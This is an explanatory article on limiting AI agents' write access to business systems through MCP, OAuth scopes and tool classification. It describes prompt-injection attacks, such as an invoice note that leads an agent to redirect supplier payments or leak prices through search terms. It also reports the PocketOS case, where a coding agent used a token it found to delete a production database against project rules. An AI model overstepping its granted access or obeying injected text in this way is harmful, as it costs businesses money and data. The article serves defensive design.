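# Separating reads from writes in AI agents that use internal business systems, and controlling writes through enterprise identity

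## How an agent reaches internal systems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call, and in what order, to carry out a task. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as fetching an invoice or releasing a payment. Companies now connect agents to the internal systems that hold their invoices, customer records and production services. Some of the operations these systems offer are reads, which return information and make no change the business cares about. Others are writes, which change a business record, move money, send a message or alter a running system. Companies often want an agent to read freely but write only under control. Whether this is possible depends on the software between the model and the internal system, on whose credentials a request carries, and on which program along the way can refuse it.

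Much of that software now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The project (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported in July that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

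For example, an agent in accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers, might have seven tools. `get_invoice` and `get_purchase_order` fetch documents, and `search_suppliers` looks up supplier records. `create_payment_draft` prepares a payment, and `release_payment` sends the money. `update_bank_details` changes the account that receives a supplier's payments, and `email_supplier` sends the supplier a message. A clerk asks the agent to check invoice 4471 from supplier 118, for €1,840, and to pay it if it matches the purchase order, the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price.

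### The path of one tool call

The clerk types into a host application, the program that runs the agent. The host keeps the conversation, sends it to the model and reads the reply. Inside the host, a component called a client maintains a connection to a single MCP server. The server offers the tools and turns each tool call into a request to an internal API, the interface that programs use to reach the finance system.

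First the client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments, and the host puts these before the model together with the clerk's request. The model then produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. At this point nothing has happened in the finance system; the host has some text in memory. The host parses the text, and the client sends the server a message like this one, shown without its routine fields:

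```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice_id": "4471" }
  }
}
```

The server checks the arguments, makes its own request to the finance API and returns the invoice to the host. The host adds the invoice to the conversation and runs the model again. The model then proposes another call, probably `get_purchase_order`. A call to `release_payment` takes the same route in the same format, and its message differs from a lookup only in the tool's name and arguments.

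### Which component can enforce a rule

If a company wants no agent to release a payment above €5,000, the easiest place to put that rule is in the model's instructions, but it is also the least reliable. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls instructions alone "a weak defense". Surapani and colleagues assume that language models are unreliable judges of what they are allowed to do, so they treat a model's output as a proposal that another component must decide on.

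The host is ordinary code and can apply the cap to every call that passes through it. Model Context Protocol's architecture documentation makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and user consent, and its *Tools* (2026) specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. But another program with the same credential can bypass the host and call the server directly. A host on an employee's laptop may also be able to run shell commands on the same machine that stores the credential file. OpenAI warns that a harness, its word for the layer connecting a model to its tools and context, provides no isolation by itself.

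The MCP server receives every call to its tools, whichever host sent it, and the specification requires it to validate inputs and control access. It has less information than the host because MCP's designers deliberately keep the full conversation from servers. The server can therefore check a payment against the €5,000 cap, but it cannot tell whether the clerk asked for a payment. The company also has to run the server itself or have grounds to trust whoever does. Otherwise, even the server's annotations describing its tools' behaviour count as untrusted.

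The finance API is the last code to run before the record changes. Every route to the record goes through it, including routes that involve no agent, so a cap placed there holds even when the model, the host and the server have all failed. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, with payment actions enforcing their own thresholds. But an API can only apply rules to the data it receives, so if it receives only an account name and an amount, it can enforce little more than a cap.

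Some companies will add a gateway between client and server. Since the July 2026 version of the protocol, each HTTP request carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block `release_payment` without reading the message body. The amount appears only in the body unless the server's developer marks that argument to be copied into a header. The specification allows this for integers, text and true-or-false values but not for decimal numbers, so a gateway that checks the cap this way would need amounts in whole cents.

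MCP does not enforce these rules itself. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the specification leaves consent, privacy and tool safety to the people who build hosts, clients and servers. The US National Security Agency found that the resulting problems include weak access controls, poor approval workflows and limited audit logging.

### Authentication, authorization and access tokens

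To decide whether to refuse a request, a component must establish who is making it (authentication) and what that party may do (authorization). A finance system can authenticate the accounts-payable agent and still have no basis for deciding whether that agent may pay invoice 4471. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. Its example of a permission is being allowed to read something, as opposed to writing it.

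MCP uses OAuth for both jobs. OAuth is a family of standards that let a person give a program access to an API without sharing a password with it. It has four roles. The user is the clerk. The client is the program requesting access, here the MCP client inside the host. The authorization server, typically part of the company's login system, issues access tokens. The API accepts or refuses those tokens, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification assigns this role to the MCP server.

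When the client first calls without a token, the server refuses with the HTTP status code 401 and points to a document from which the client can find the authorization server. The client opens a browser window, where the clerk logs in and agrees to the access. The authorization server then sends back a code, which the client trades for a token. From then on the client attaches the token to every request. The contents of such a token might look like this:

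```json
{
  "sub": "clerk-27",
  "scope": "invoices:read orders:read",
  "aud": "https://mcp.finance.example",
  "exp": 1796307300
}
```

The subject (`sub`) identifies whom the token represents. The scope lists the operations the token permits, and the audience (`aud`) names the one service it is meant for. The expiry (`exp`) is a time in seconds since the start of 1970, in this case 14:15 UTC on 3 December 2026. The server checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, that the audience is the server's own address, and that the scope covers the requested operation. If the token has expired, the server returns another 401. If the agent calls `release_payment` with the token above, the server should return 403, "forbidden", and name the missing scope. The client may then ask the authorization server for a token with a wider scope, so whether the refusal holds depends on the rules for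 granting one.

Scopes are also broad. A scope such as `payments:release` doesn't specify an invoice, supplier or amount. Surapani and colleagues make the same criticism of `email.send`, which covers any message to any recipient. An agent can therefore hold a valid token for an operation that nobody asked it to perform.

The MCP server is itself a client of the finance API and needs its own credential to call it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbid the server from forwarding the token it received. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explain that if it did, the finance API might accept a token that nobody had checked, its logs might attribute the request to the wrong party, and a thief could use one stolen token at several services. But authorization is optional in MCP, and a server running as a local process gets its credentials from its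 environment. The ban on forwarding also doesn't determine how much the server's own credential should permit. The convenient choice is a service account, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person, with enough permissions for every tool to work.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that is written to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Suppose the notes field of invoice 4471 says that supplier 118 has changed banks and that its account details must be updated before payment. The agent fetches the invoice with a harmless read, and the host places the supplier's text in the same conversation as the clerk's request. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content. Developers train models to resist such text, but the training gives no guarantee. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction,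 it proposes a call to `update_bank_details`, and whether that call succeeds depends on the credential.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, whose developer knows in advance which records it will touch. Because an agent chooses its tools as it works, it is tempting to grant it in advance every privilege that any task might need.

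*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, shows why the surplus is dangerous. It recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there wrote statistics on its own use to a file in a system directory named SYSX, so the operators had given it a licence to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the billing information was lost.

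Hardy traces the fault to a program running "with authority stemming from two sources". The compiler used its own authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it could not indicate which one a given write relied on. A confused deputy is a program like this that is tricked into using its own authority for someone else. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and permit its use. The user would then have needed to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user would not have had.

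An agent with a broad credential is in much the same position as the compiler. Its finance permissions correspond to the compiler's licence, and the sentence in the invoice corresponds to the file name the user typed. The supplier is not authorized to alter payment records, but it can send text to an agent that is. The finance API accepts the agent's request because the credential is valid, much as the operating system accepted the compiler's. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority.

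Injected text can change which operation an agent calls, whereas the Tymshare user could choose only which file the compiler wrote to. Least privilege limits the damage a deceived agent can do, but it does not make the agent harder to deceive. In Hardy's story, a user could still have ruined the statistics file by naming it, even if the compiler had been able to write to nothing else in SYSX. Similarly, an agent that can pay only supplier 118 might still pay that supplier for a false invoice.

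### One service account behind seven tools

Suppose the MCP server reaches the finance API through one service account with full finance permissions. The clerk's task needs very little of what that account allows:

| Tool | What the task needs | What the account also allows |
|---|---|---|
| `get_invoice` | Read invoice 4471 | Read every invoice in the company |
| `get_purchase_order` | Read the matching order | Read every order, including prices agreed with competitors |
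| `search_suppliers` | Check the record of supplier 118 | Read the records of all suppliers |
| `create_payment_draft` | Draft €1,840 to supplier 118 | Draft any amount to any supplier |
| `release_payment` | Release that draft if the documents match | Release any draft, including one that a colleague is still checking |
| `update_bank_details` | Nothing | Redirect any supplier's payments |
| `email_supplier` | Nothing, unless the documents disagree | Send company data to any supplier |

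If the agent acts on the invoice's sentence about the new bank, two calls are enough for a theft. The agent changes the account details and then releases the €1,840. Because the false details stay on file, later payments to supplier 118 also go to the wrong account, including those employees make by hand. A different sentence could have the agent look up competitors' prices and email them to the supplier. That would change no finance record, but nobody could take the email back.

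The service account can cause harm even without an attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew an expiring document-signing subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and amount may both be within the rules, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A clerk whose own login permits viewing invoices but not releasing payments can also get a payment released by asking the agent, because the finance API checks the service account's permissions, not the clerk's. The API's log will list the service account as the author of every change, whether the change was prompted by the clerk, the model or a line in a supplier's invoice.

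## Why reading and writing need different permissions

The basic reason for separate permissions is that a mistaken write stays in the record, can trigger other systems and may be impossible to reverse, while an agent can usually just discard the result of a mistaken read. Suppose the accounts-payable agent confuses two invoice numbers and fetches 4417 instead of 4471. It can fetch the right one, and the company is no worse off. But if it pays the wrong invoice, the payment enters the ledger and the bank moves the money. The finance system may also mark the invoice as settled, so that nobody looks at it again. An employee can ask the supplier for a refund, but only after someone notices the mistake.

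Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can induce more of them through prompt injection. Even at a low error rate, an error becomes likely over many calls. If an agent gets one call in a thousand wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 2,000 calls is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If those calls are lookups, the errors waste a little work, but if they are payments, at least one is probably wrong. The average error rate is also a poor guide to the harm an attacker can do, because attackers try to induce the errors that benefit them most, such as changes to bank details.

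Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) argue in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that an agent with a person's credential gets that person's access without the judgment the person normally applies in using it. Clerks make mistakes too, but a clerk who can open every supplier's record opens the few they need, and asks a colleague when something looks odd. Conventional software has no judgment either, but OpenAI points out that it stops when an input falls outside its rules, whereas an agent may look for another way to proceed. Agents also work at software speed, so having a person check every call in advance would slow them to a human pace and remove much of the reason for using them.

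The argument so far shows only that a company should limit write authority. The reason to grant it separately from read access is that an agent may need to read many more records than it needs to act on. To find the order that matches an invoice, it may have to search hundreds of orders, because it cannot know beforehand which one is relevant. It then needs to make only one payment to one supplier. If a single permission covers both tasks, it must be broad enough for the search, so it also lets the agent pay any supplier whose orders it can read.

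### Older versions of the rule

In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the Eiffel programming language, proposed a similar rule for a different reason. Under his rule, called command–query separation, each routine in a program should be either a query, which returns information, or a command, which changes something, but never both. Programmers can then call any query as often as necessary, even while debugging, without disturbing the program. Queries must not make changes that the rest of the program can observe, but they can still store a result to return it faster next time. Similarly, `get_invoice` is still a read if the finance system logs each access. Some useful operations break the rule, such as taking the next item from a queue, which both returns the item and removes it.

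The web also separates reads from writes. Every HTTP request names a method, such as GET, POST or DELETE. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe, but POST and DELETE are not. Crawlers and caches rely on this distinction to fetch pages automatically without doing damage. The protocol doesn't stop a server from deleting a file in response to a GET, so this works only if developers write the server to follow the standard.

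HTTP methods can also make a read look like a possible write. Developers often send a complicated search by POST because it does not fit in a web address. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) proposed a safe method whose requests can carry a body, and http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists it as a numbered standard. HTTP methods still don't help much to separate reads from writes in MCP, where clients send every tool call by POST, including lookups.

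Meyer's rule and the HTTP standard classify operations, while the Clark–Wilson model, which comes from accounting practice, covers who may change business data and how. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented it in 1987. They argued that computer security had focused on secrecy, the military's concern, and neglected data integrity, which matters more to most businesses. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes from a Purdue University course, stresses that even authorized users must not be able to alter data in ways that damage the company's assets.

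Under the model, users change important data only by running approved programs, which take the data from one valid state to another, as a bookkeeping program does when it matches every debit with a credit. The system lists which users may run which programs on which data. Clark and Wilson illustrated the division of duties with purchasing. One person authorizes the order, and others record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorize the payment. Someone who could do all four could order from a fictitious company and pay it.

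A company could apply both parts of Clark–Wilson to its agent. `release_payment` would be a well-formed transaction if it ran only when the order, the delivery record and the invoice agreed. Dividing the duties would stop an agent that created a draft from also releasing it. Clark–Wilson is a closer precedent for this problem than the two classifications because neither control depends on the agent being honest or correct.

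### When following a link deleted the page

In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that people installed on their own computers. It fetched linked pages before anyone clicked, so that they would appear faster. Following a link sends a GET request, so this should have been harmless under the HTTP standard, but many web applications had put actions behind ordinary links.

Customers of the software company 37signals reported that pages were disappearing from Backpack, its online organizer. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog, Signal v. Noise, says the accelerator was following links marked "delete this". A confirmation prompt did not prevent the deletions, because the accelerator requested the link's address without running the script that displayed the prompt. One reader replied that the program had deleted important sales leads from a company database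 that morning. Other readers tested it and disagreed about which links it fetched, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

37signals could point to the HTTP standard of the time, which advised that GET "should not" do more than retrieve. In standards language, that wording allows exceptions. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued that a login page had always kept crawlers out, and that many developers considered this enough reason to make an exception. The programmer Simon Willison agreed at first, but an update to Willison (2005), *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, reports that he changed his mind because a malicious web page could make a logged-in user's browser send one of those dangerous GET requests without any accelerator. The browser is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, since it holds the user's session and the attacker supplies the address. Willison added that using POST would not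 prevent this attack either. Correctly marking a request as GET or POST lets well-behaved software avoid the dangerous ones, but it doesn't establish who wanted the request.

ImperialViolet (2005), a blog by a Google employee, recalled an earlier case in which Google's crawler erased an early wiki-like site by following the "Delete this page" link at the bottom of each page. The blogger believed that Google then recovered the contents from its own crawl data for the owner.

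Both the login and the confirmation prompt were designed for a human user. Like the accelerator, an agent works inside somebody's login and calls the operations behind the screens directly. Letting it read freely is therefore safe only if the operations a company classifies as reads are harmless. Another reader of the 37signals post described systems in which fetching a record for editing also locked everyone else out of it. An agent reading through such a system could stop an office from working without changing the contents of any record.

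### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts that agree on the main events.

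The fullest account comes from Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing, when it found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an API token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway's API carried it out immediately. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, which were stored on the volume itself.

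Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, while people arrived at rental counters to collect cars. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement on 27 April that the company had recovered the data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the customer has everything back.

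Some victims are less lucky. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes months of lost work and a show that cannot air.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, and that this one had access to the whole account because the setup screen did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, and mentions granular permissions only for third-party apps, which use OAuth. A token limited to staging should have prevented a request to production. But Abdelwahab does not describe any ordinary token that could manage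 production domains without also being able to delete production volumes.

Railway's API did distinguish reads from writes. The agent's request began with `mutation`, which marks a write in GraphQL, the API's query language. But the permission did not depend on that label. Railway's dashboard delayed the same deletion by 48 hours so that a user could undo it, while the API had no delay. As with the prompts of 2005, the protection was in the part of the product that people use. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

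Nobody appears to have attacked PocketOS. Crane says the project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's after-the-fact account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. The missing safeguard is better documented, since both sides agree that the deletion request took effect without a second decision.

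Splitting the agent's official permissions would not have been enough here. PocketOS never gave the agent the token; the agent found it by reading files. An agent with read-only credentials can still make changes if the company leaves a broader credential where the agent can read it.

### Reads that cannot be taken back

The token file is an unusual case of a read that led to lasting harm. Reads more commonly cause such harm by disclosing information, and this is the best reason to doubt this section's argument. Railway could restore a deleted volume within days, but a company cannot take back a price list once a competitor has seen it. OpenAI accepts that reading sensitive data may change nothing in a system, "but disclosure cannot always be undone." The premise that an agent can discard a mistaken read holds only while the information stays with people entitled to have it.

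An agent can leak data that it reads with one tool by sending it out with another. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send private data out through the external channel. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which combined all three capabilities. It could read both public issues, which anyone may file, and private code repositories, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material.

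An agent can send data out through a tool that appears only to read. Willison notes that any tool able to make a web request is enough, even one that only loads an image, because the address it requests can contain the stolen data. If the accounts-payable agent had a tool for looking up companies in an outside register, an injected instruction could make it search for a name with a competitor's prices appended. The register's operator, or whoever controlled the address, would receive the prices. The lookup would still count as a read under the definition of a read as an operation that changes nothing.

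Leaks don't require an attacker either. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent reading a secret into the model's context and then revealing it in an ordinary message. For example, an agent might tell supplier 118 that its price is high and quote another supplier's figure to prove it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's combination. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. Because the third property includes changing state, the rule covers damage to records as well as the data theft that concerns Willison.

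The accounts-payable agent has all of these properties. It reads invoices written by suppliers, searches private finance records, and can send money and email. It needs both the invoices and the records to do its job, so the remaining way to follow Meta's rule is to separate writes from reads by putting payments and messages behind a check.

It does not do so for every agent. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can both access production systems and change them, with filters that admit only data from trusted authors. The PocketOS agent may have met the rule in a similar way, since nothing in Crane's account suggests that it read hostile text. Meta warns that the rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and PocketOS suffered from both.

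### What an agent can finish alone

OpenAI's August 2026 guide defines an agent's maximum completed effect as the most serious result it can bring about before someone or something else has to make a new decision. This measure applies with or without an attacker, and it differs from what the agent can reach. For example, a support agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies can reach a great deal, but it cannot send a reply on its own if a person must approve each one. OpenAI adds that approval does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive data or stop that data from leaving by another permitted path.

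The decision has to be independent of the agent. A `confirm` argument that the model can fill in adds no protection, and Crane asks for confirmations that an agent cannot complete automatically. Railway's 48-hour delay falls between the two, because the deletion goes ahead if nobody acts, but someone has time to stop it.

The measure also has to cover sequences of calls. Releasing one draft of €1,840 may be acceptable, and releasing forty of them in a minute may not, though each call looks the same. For the accounts-payable agent, the result depends on which tools work without approval:

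| Tools that work without approval | Worst result the agent can complete alone |
|---|---|
| All seven | Redirect suppliers' payments and release every draft |
| Lookups, drafts and `email_supplier` | Email confidential prices to a competitor |
| Lookups, drafts and an outside company register | Leak the same prices through search terms |
| Lookups and drafts | Fill the payment queue with false drafts |
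| Lookups only | Give the clerk a wrong answer |

Withholding write tools prevents an agent's own calls from changing the company's records or moving its money, as long as the read tools have no side effects and the agent cannot obtain a credential with more permissions. Protecting confidentiality instead requires restricting what the agent can read, reducing the ways it can send data out, or both. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, but classifies both exporting and deleting data as high-impact actions.

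Filtering what a read returns also helps, though imperfectly. Millstone and colleagues tested a layer between the agent and the internal system that removes protected fields and blocks forbidden calls. In four trials, the agent still reconstructed an exact protected value in its final answer, although that value had never entered its context. In another trial, the number of rows left after filtering revealed the protected information.

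The case in the last row of the table can still cause harm. If the agent reports that a false invoice matches its purchase order, and the clerk believes it, the clerk will make the payment. Separating reads from writes leaves the write to a person, but that person may decide entirely on the basis of what the agent read.

### The cost of withholding writes

A read-only agent leaves much of the work undone. It can match a hundred invoices to their orders overnight, but a clerk still has to enter a hundred payments in the morning. Meta concedes that human approval may be disruptive or ineffective for unattended background processes, and that some sought-after uses don't fit its rule well.

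Millstone and colleagues tested the effect of enforcement in 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work and requests. Some agents had only instructions to follow, and others worked behind the enforcement layer. With enforcement, the share of tasks that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. The main measure of violations, which covered exposed data and forbidden changes, fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of work that was both useful and free of violations rose by 21.8 percentage points in the paired comparison, so a good part of what the agents without enforcement completed had involved breaking a rule. The experiment restricted reads as well as writes, so it does not show how much of the drop in fulfilled tasks came from withholding writes. It also did not evaluate production write controls or lasting human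 approvals.

OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed tools. Microsoft describes how an agent's access can also grow over time. A team gives an agent a broad reader role because the first use only involves looking things up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than intended instead of redesigning the role. Teams may abandon an outright ban on writes the first time they find a useful exception.

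The alternative is to give the agent writes that have no final effect. `create_payment_draft` changes a record, but no money moves until someone releases the draft, so the agent can prepare all hundred payments and leave the clerk to check them. Abdelwahab describes the same arrangement at Railway, whose own agent stages destructive changes for a user to review before they take effect. How much protection this gives depends on the reviewer. Meta notes that a design that satisfies its rule can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

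## Sorting tools into reads and writes, and enforcing the split

A tool's name is weak evidence of what the tool does. `get_invoice` might mark the invoice as opened, and `search_suppliers` might save every search. Before a company lets its agent read freely, someone has to check what each operation changes, record the findings, and put the resulting rule in a component that can block a call.

### Classifying the tools

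1. List every operation the agent could call. One reply to `tools/list` may be incomplete, because Model Context Protocol now allows a server to show each caller only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. It is safer to work from the server's source code, or from a list obtained with the broadest credential.
2. Ask what lasting change each operation could cause, given the worst arguments it accepts. A tool that runs any SQL query counts as everything its database account may do. Effects in other systems count too, since saving a record may trigger an email or start a scheduled job.
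3. Split any tool that both reads and writes. If `get_invoice` has an optional `mark_reviewed` argument, the marking belongs in a separate tool. Otherwise whoever grants the lookup also grants the change, and a gateway that decides by tool name cannot separate them.
4. Record the expected effect in a file that the company controls, with the version of the server that the reviewer examined.
5. Treat an operation as a write until someone has established that it is a read. A lookup restricted by mistake delays a clerk, but a payment permitted by mistake loses money.

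The record for one tool might look like this:

```yaml
tool: create_payment_draft
server: finance-mcp 3.2
class: write
effect: adds one payment draft; moves no money
undo: delete the draft before anyone releases it
leaves_company: no
reviewed: 2026-12-01
```

Software can then derive the labels that other components need. StackOne, which sells connectors for agents, records effects such as read, write or delete for each action. It labels an action read-only if every effect is a read or a search, and destructive if any effect is a deletion. That definition of destructive is too narrow for accounts payable, because `update_bank_details` would count as an ordinary write even though it overwrites an account number. Developers can override the derived labels.

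For the accounts-payable agent, the classification might come out as follows:

| Tool | Class | Lasting change | Sensitivity of the data | Reversibility | Does data leave the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_invoice` | Read | None | Medium: one supplier's charges and bank details | Nothing to reverse | No |
| `get_purchase_order` | Read | None | High: agreed prices | Nothing to reverse | No |
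| `search_suppliers` | Read | None | High: bank and contact details of many suppliers | Nothing to reverse | No |
| `create_payment_draft` | Write | Adds a draft | Medium: supplier and amount | Easy until someone releases the draft | No |
| `release_payment` | Write | Moves money and changes the ledger | High: payment details | Depends on the bank or the supplier | Yes, to both |
| `update_bank_details` | Write | Overwrites the stored account | High: bank details | Staff can restore the old details, but not recall payments already sent | No |
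| `email_supplier` | Write | Sends a message | Depends on the text | None | Yes |

The additional columns record differences that the class leaves out. The last column assumes that the company runs the model itself or has already agreed to share this data with the model's provider. Otherwise, all three lookups also send data outside the company, because the host passes every result to the model.

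### Hard cases

The HTTP method does not determine whether a tool is a read or a write. A supplier search sent by POST is still a read, and a GET request that approves an invoice, perhaps through a link in an email, is a write. An agent could follow such a link with a general tool for fetching web pages, so that tool is a write wherever the agent's login or network access would make the link work.

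SQL has a similar problem, because a `SELECT` statement normally retrieves rows but can also call a function that inserts records or sends a message. In the PostgreSQL database, a `SELECT` can even call a built-in function that disconnects another user. A filter that looks for words such as `UPDATE` and `DELETE` will miss these writes. A tool that accepts any `SELECT` therefore counts as a write unless the database limits which functions it can call. If a tool runs a fixed query in which only the invoice number changes, a reviewer can classify it once.

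A bulk export changes nothing, so it is a read, though a highly sensitive one. If it also saves a file to a shared folder or creates a download link, it is a write as well. An agent may not need a dedicated export tool, because calling `search_suppliers` with an empty search term and no limit on results does the same thing. The company can cap the rows a search returns and put larger exports in a separate tool with its own approval.

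Saving a draft payment is a write. Its effects are usually minor, but they depend on what the finance system does with drafts. The system may reserve part of a budget or notify a manager. If it releases all outstanding drafts at five o'clock, saving a draft amounts to making a payment.

Fetching a message may also mark it as seen, and definitions differ on whether that is a read. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the official C# library, describes read-only tools as ones that have no side effects beyond using computing resources and do not create, update or delete data in any system. A fetch that sets a "seen" flag does not meet that definition. Taken literally, the definition also excludes a lookup that adds a line to an access log.

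The earlier test of whether the business cares about the change is more useful. In a shared inbox where clerks open only unread messages, an agent that marks a supplier's complaint as seen may cause everyone to miss it, so marking it is a write. In an archive, the "seen" flag may not matter to anyone. IMAP, a common protocol for reading mail, lets a program fetch a message without setting the flag, so a developer can offer the fetch as a read and the marking as a separate write.

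### MCP's four annotations

Since March 2025 an MCP server has been able to describe each tool's behaviour with four true-or-false annotations:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if omitted |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not only additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
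| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

In Model Context Protocol's schema, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false. By default, a tool without annotations counts as a write that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the annotations or their defaults in the July specification.

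A server could describe `update_bank_details` like this:

```json
{
  "name": "update_bank_details",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The tool is idempotent because setting the same account number twice leaves the same number on file.

The annotations cover less than the company's own table. A developer could honestly mark `email_supplier` as non-destructive because it only adds a message, although nobody can take the message back. No annotation covers the sensitivity of the data. The lookup in an outside company register would be marked read-only and open-world, although its search terms could leak prices. What counts as outside also depends on the deployment. A March blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that it might mean anything beyond the corporate network or anything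 beyond the local machine.

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. According to the blog post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much to rely on it.

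Hosts mostly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A false `readOnlyHint: true` can remove a prompt before a write, while a false `destructiveHint: true` only adds an unnecessary prompt. A host can therefore add a prompt with little risk when an untrusted server marks a tool as destructive, but it should not skip one because such a server marks a tool as read-only.

A company that writes its own server has more reason to trust the annotations, though its developers can still make mistakes. The Model Context Protocol distinguishes hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. If safety depends on a label being true, the guarantee should come from the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

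### How many tools have annotations

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the annotations on public tools. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested the tool list of all 9,234 servers that had a remote address, without calling any of the tools. Of these servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. The census excludes unreachable servers and those that run only as local programs.

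One publisher, Pipeworx, accounts for 45.0% of the tools and sets all four annotations on every one of them, which changes some of the results greatly:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| No annotation | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| `destructiveHint` set where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive writes | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of all tools, but it applies to only 12.9% of all tools because the others with this annotation are also marked read-only. Counting how often a field appears therefore overstates how much a client learns from it. The two `destructiveHint` figures in the table hardly depend on Pipeworx, unlike the share of tools without annotations.

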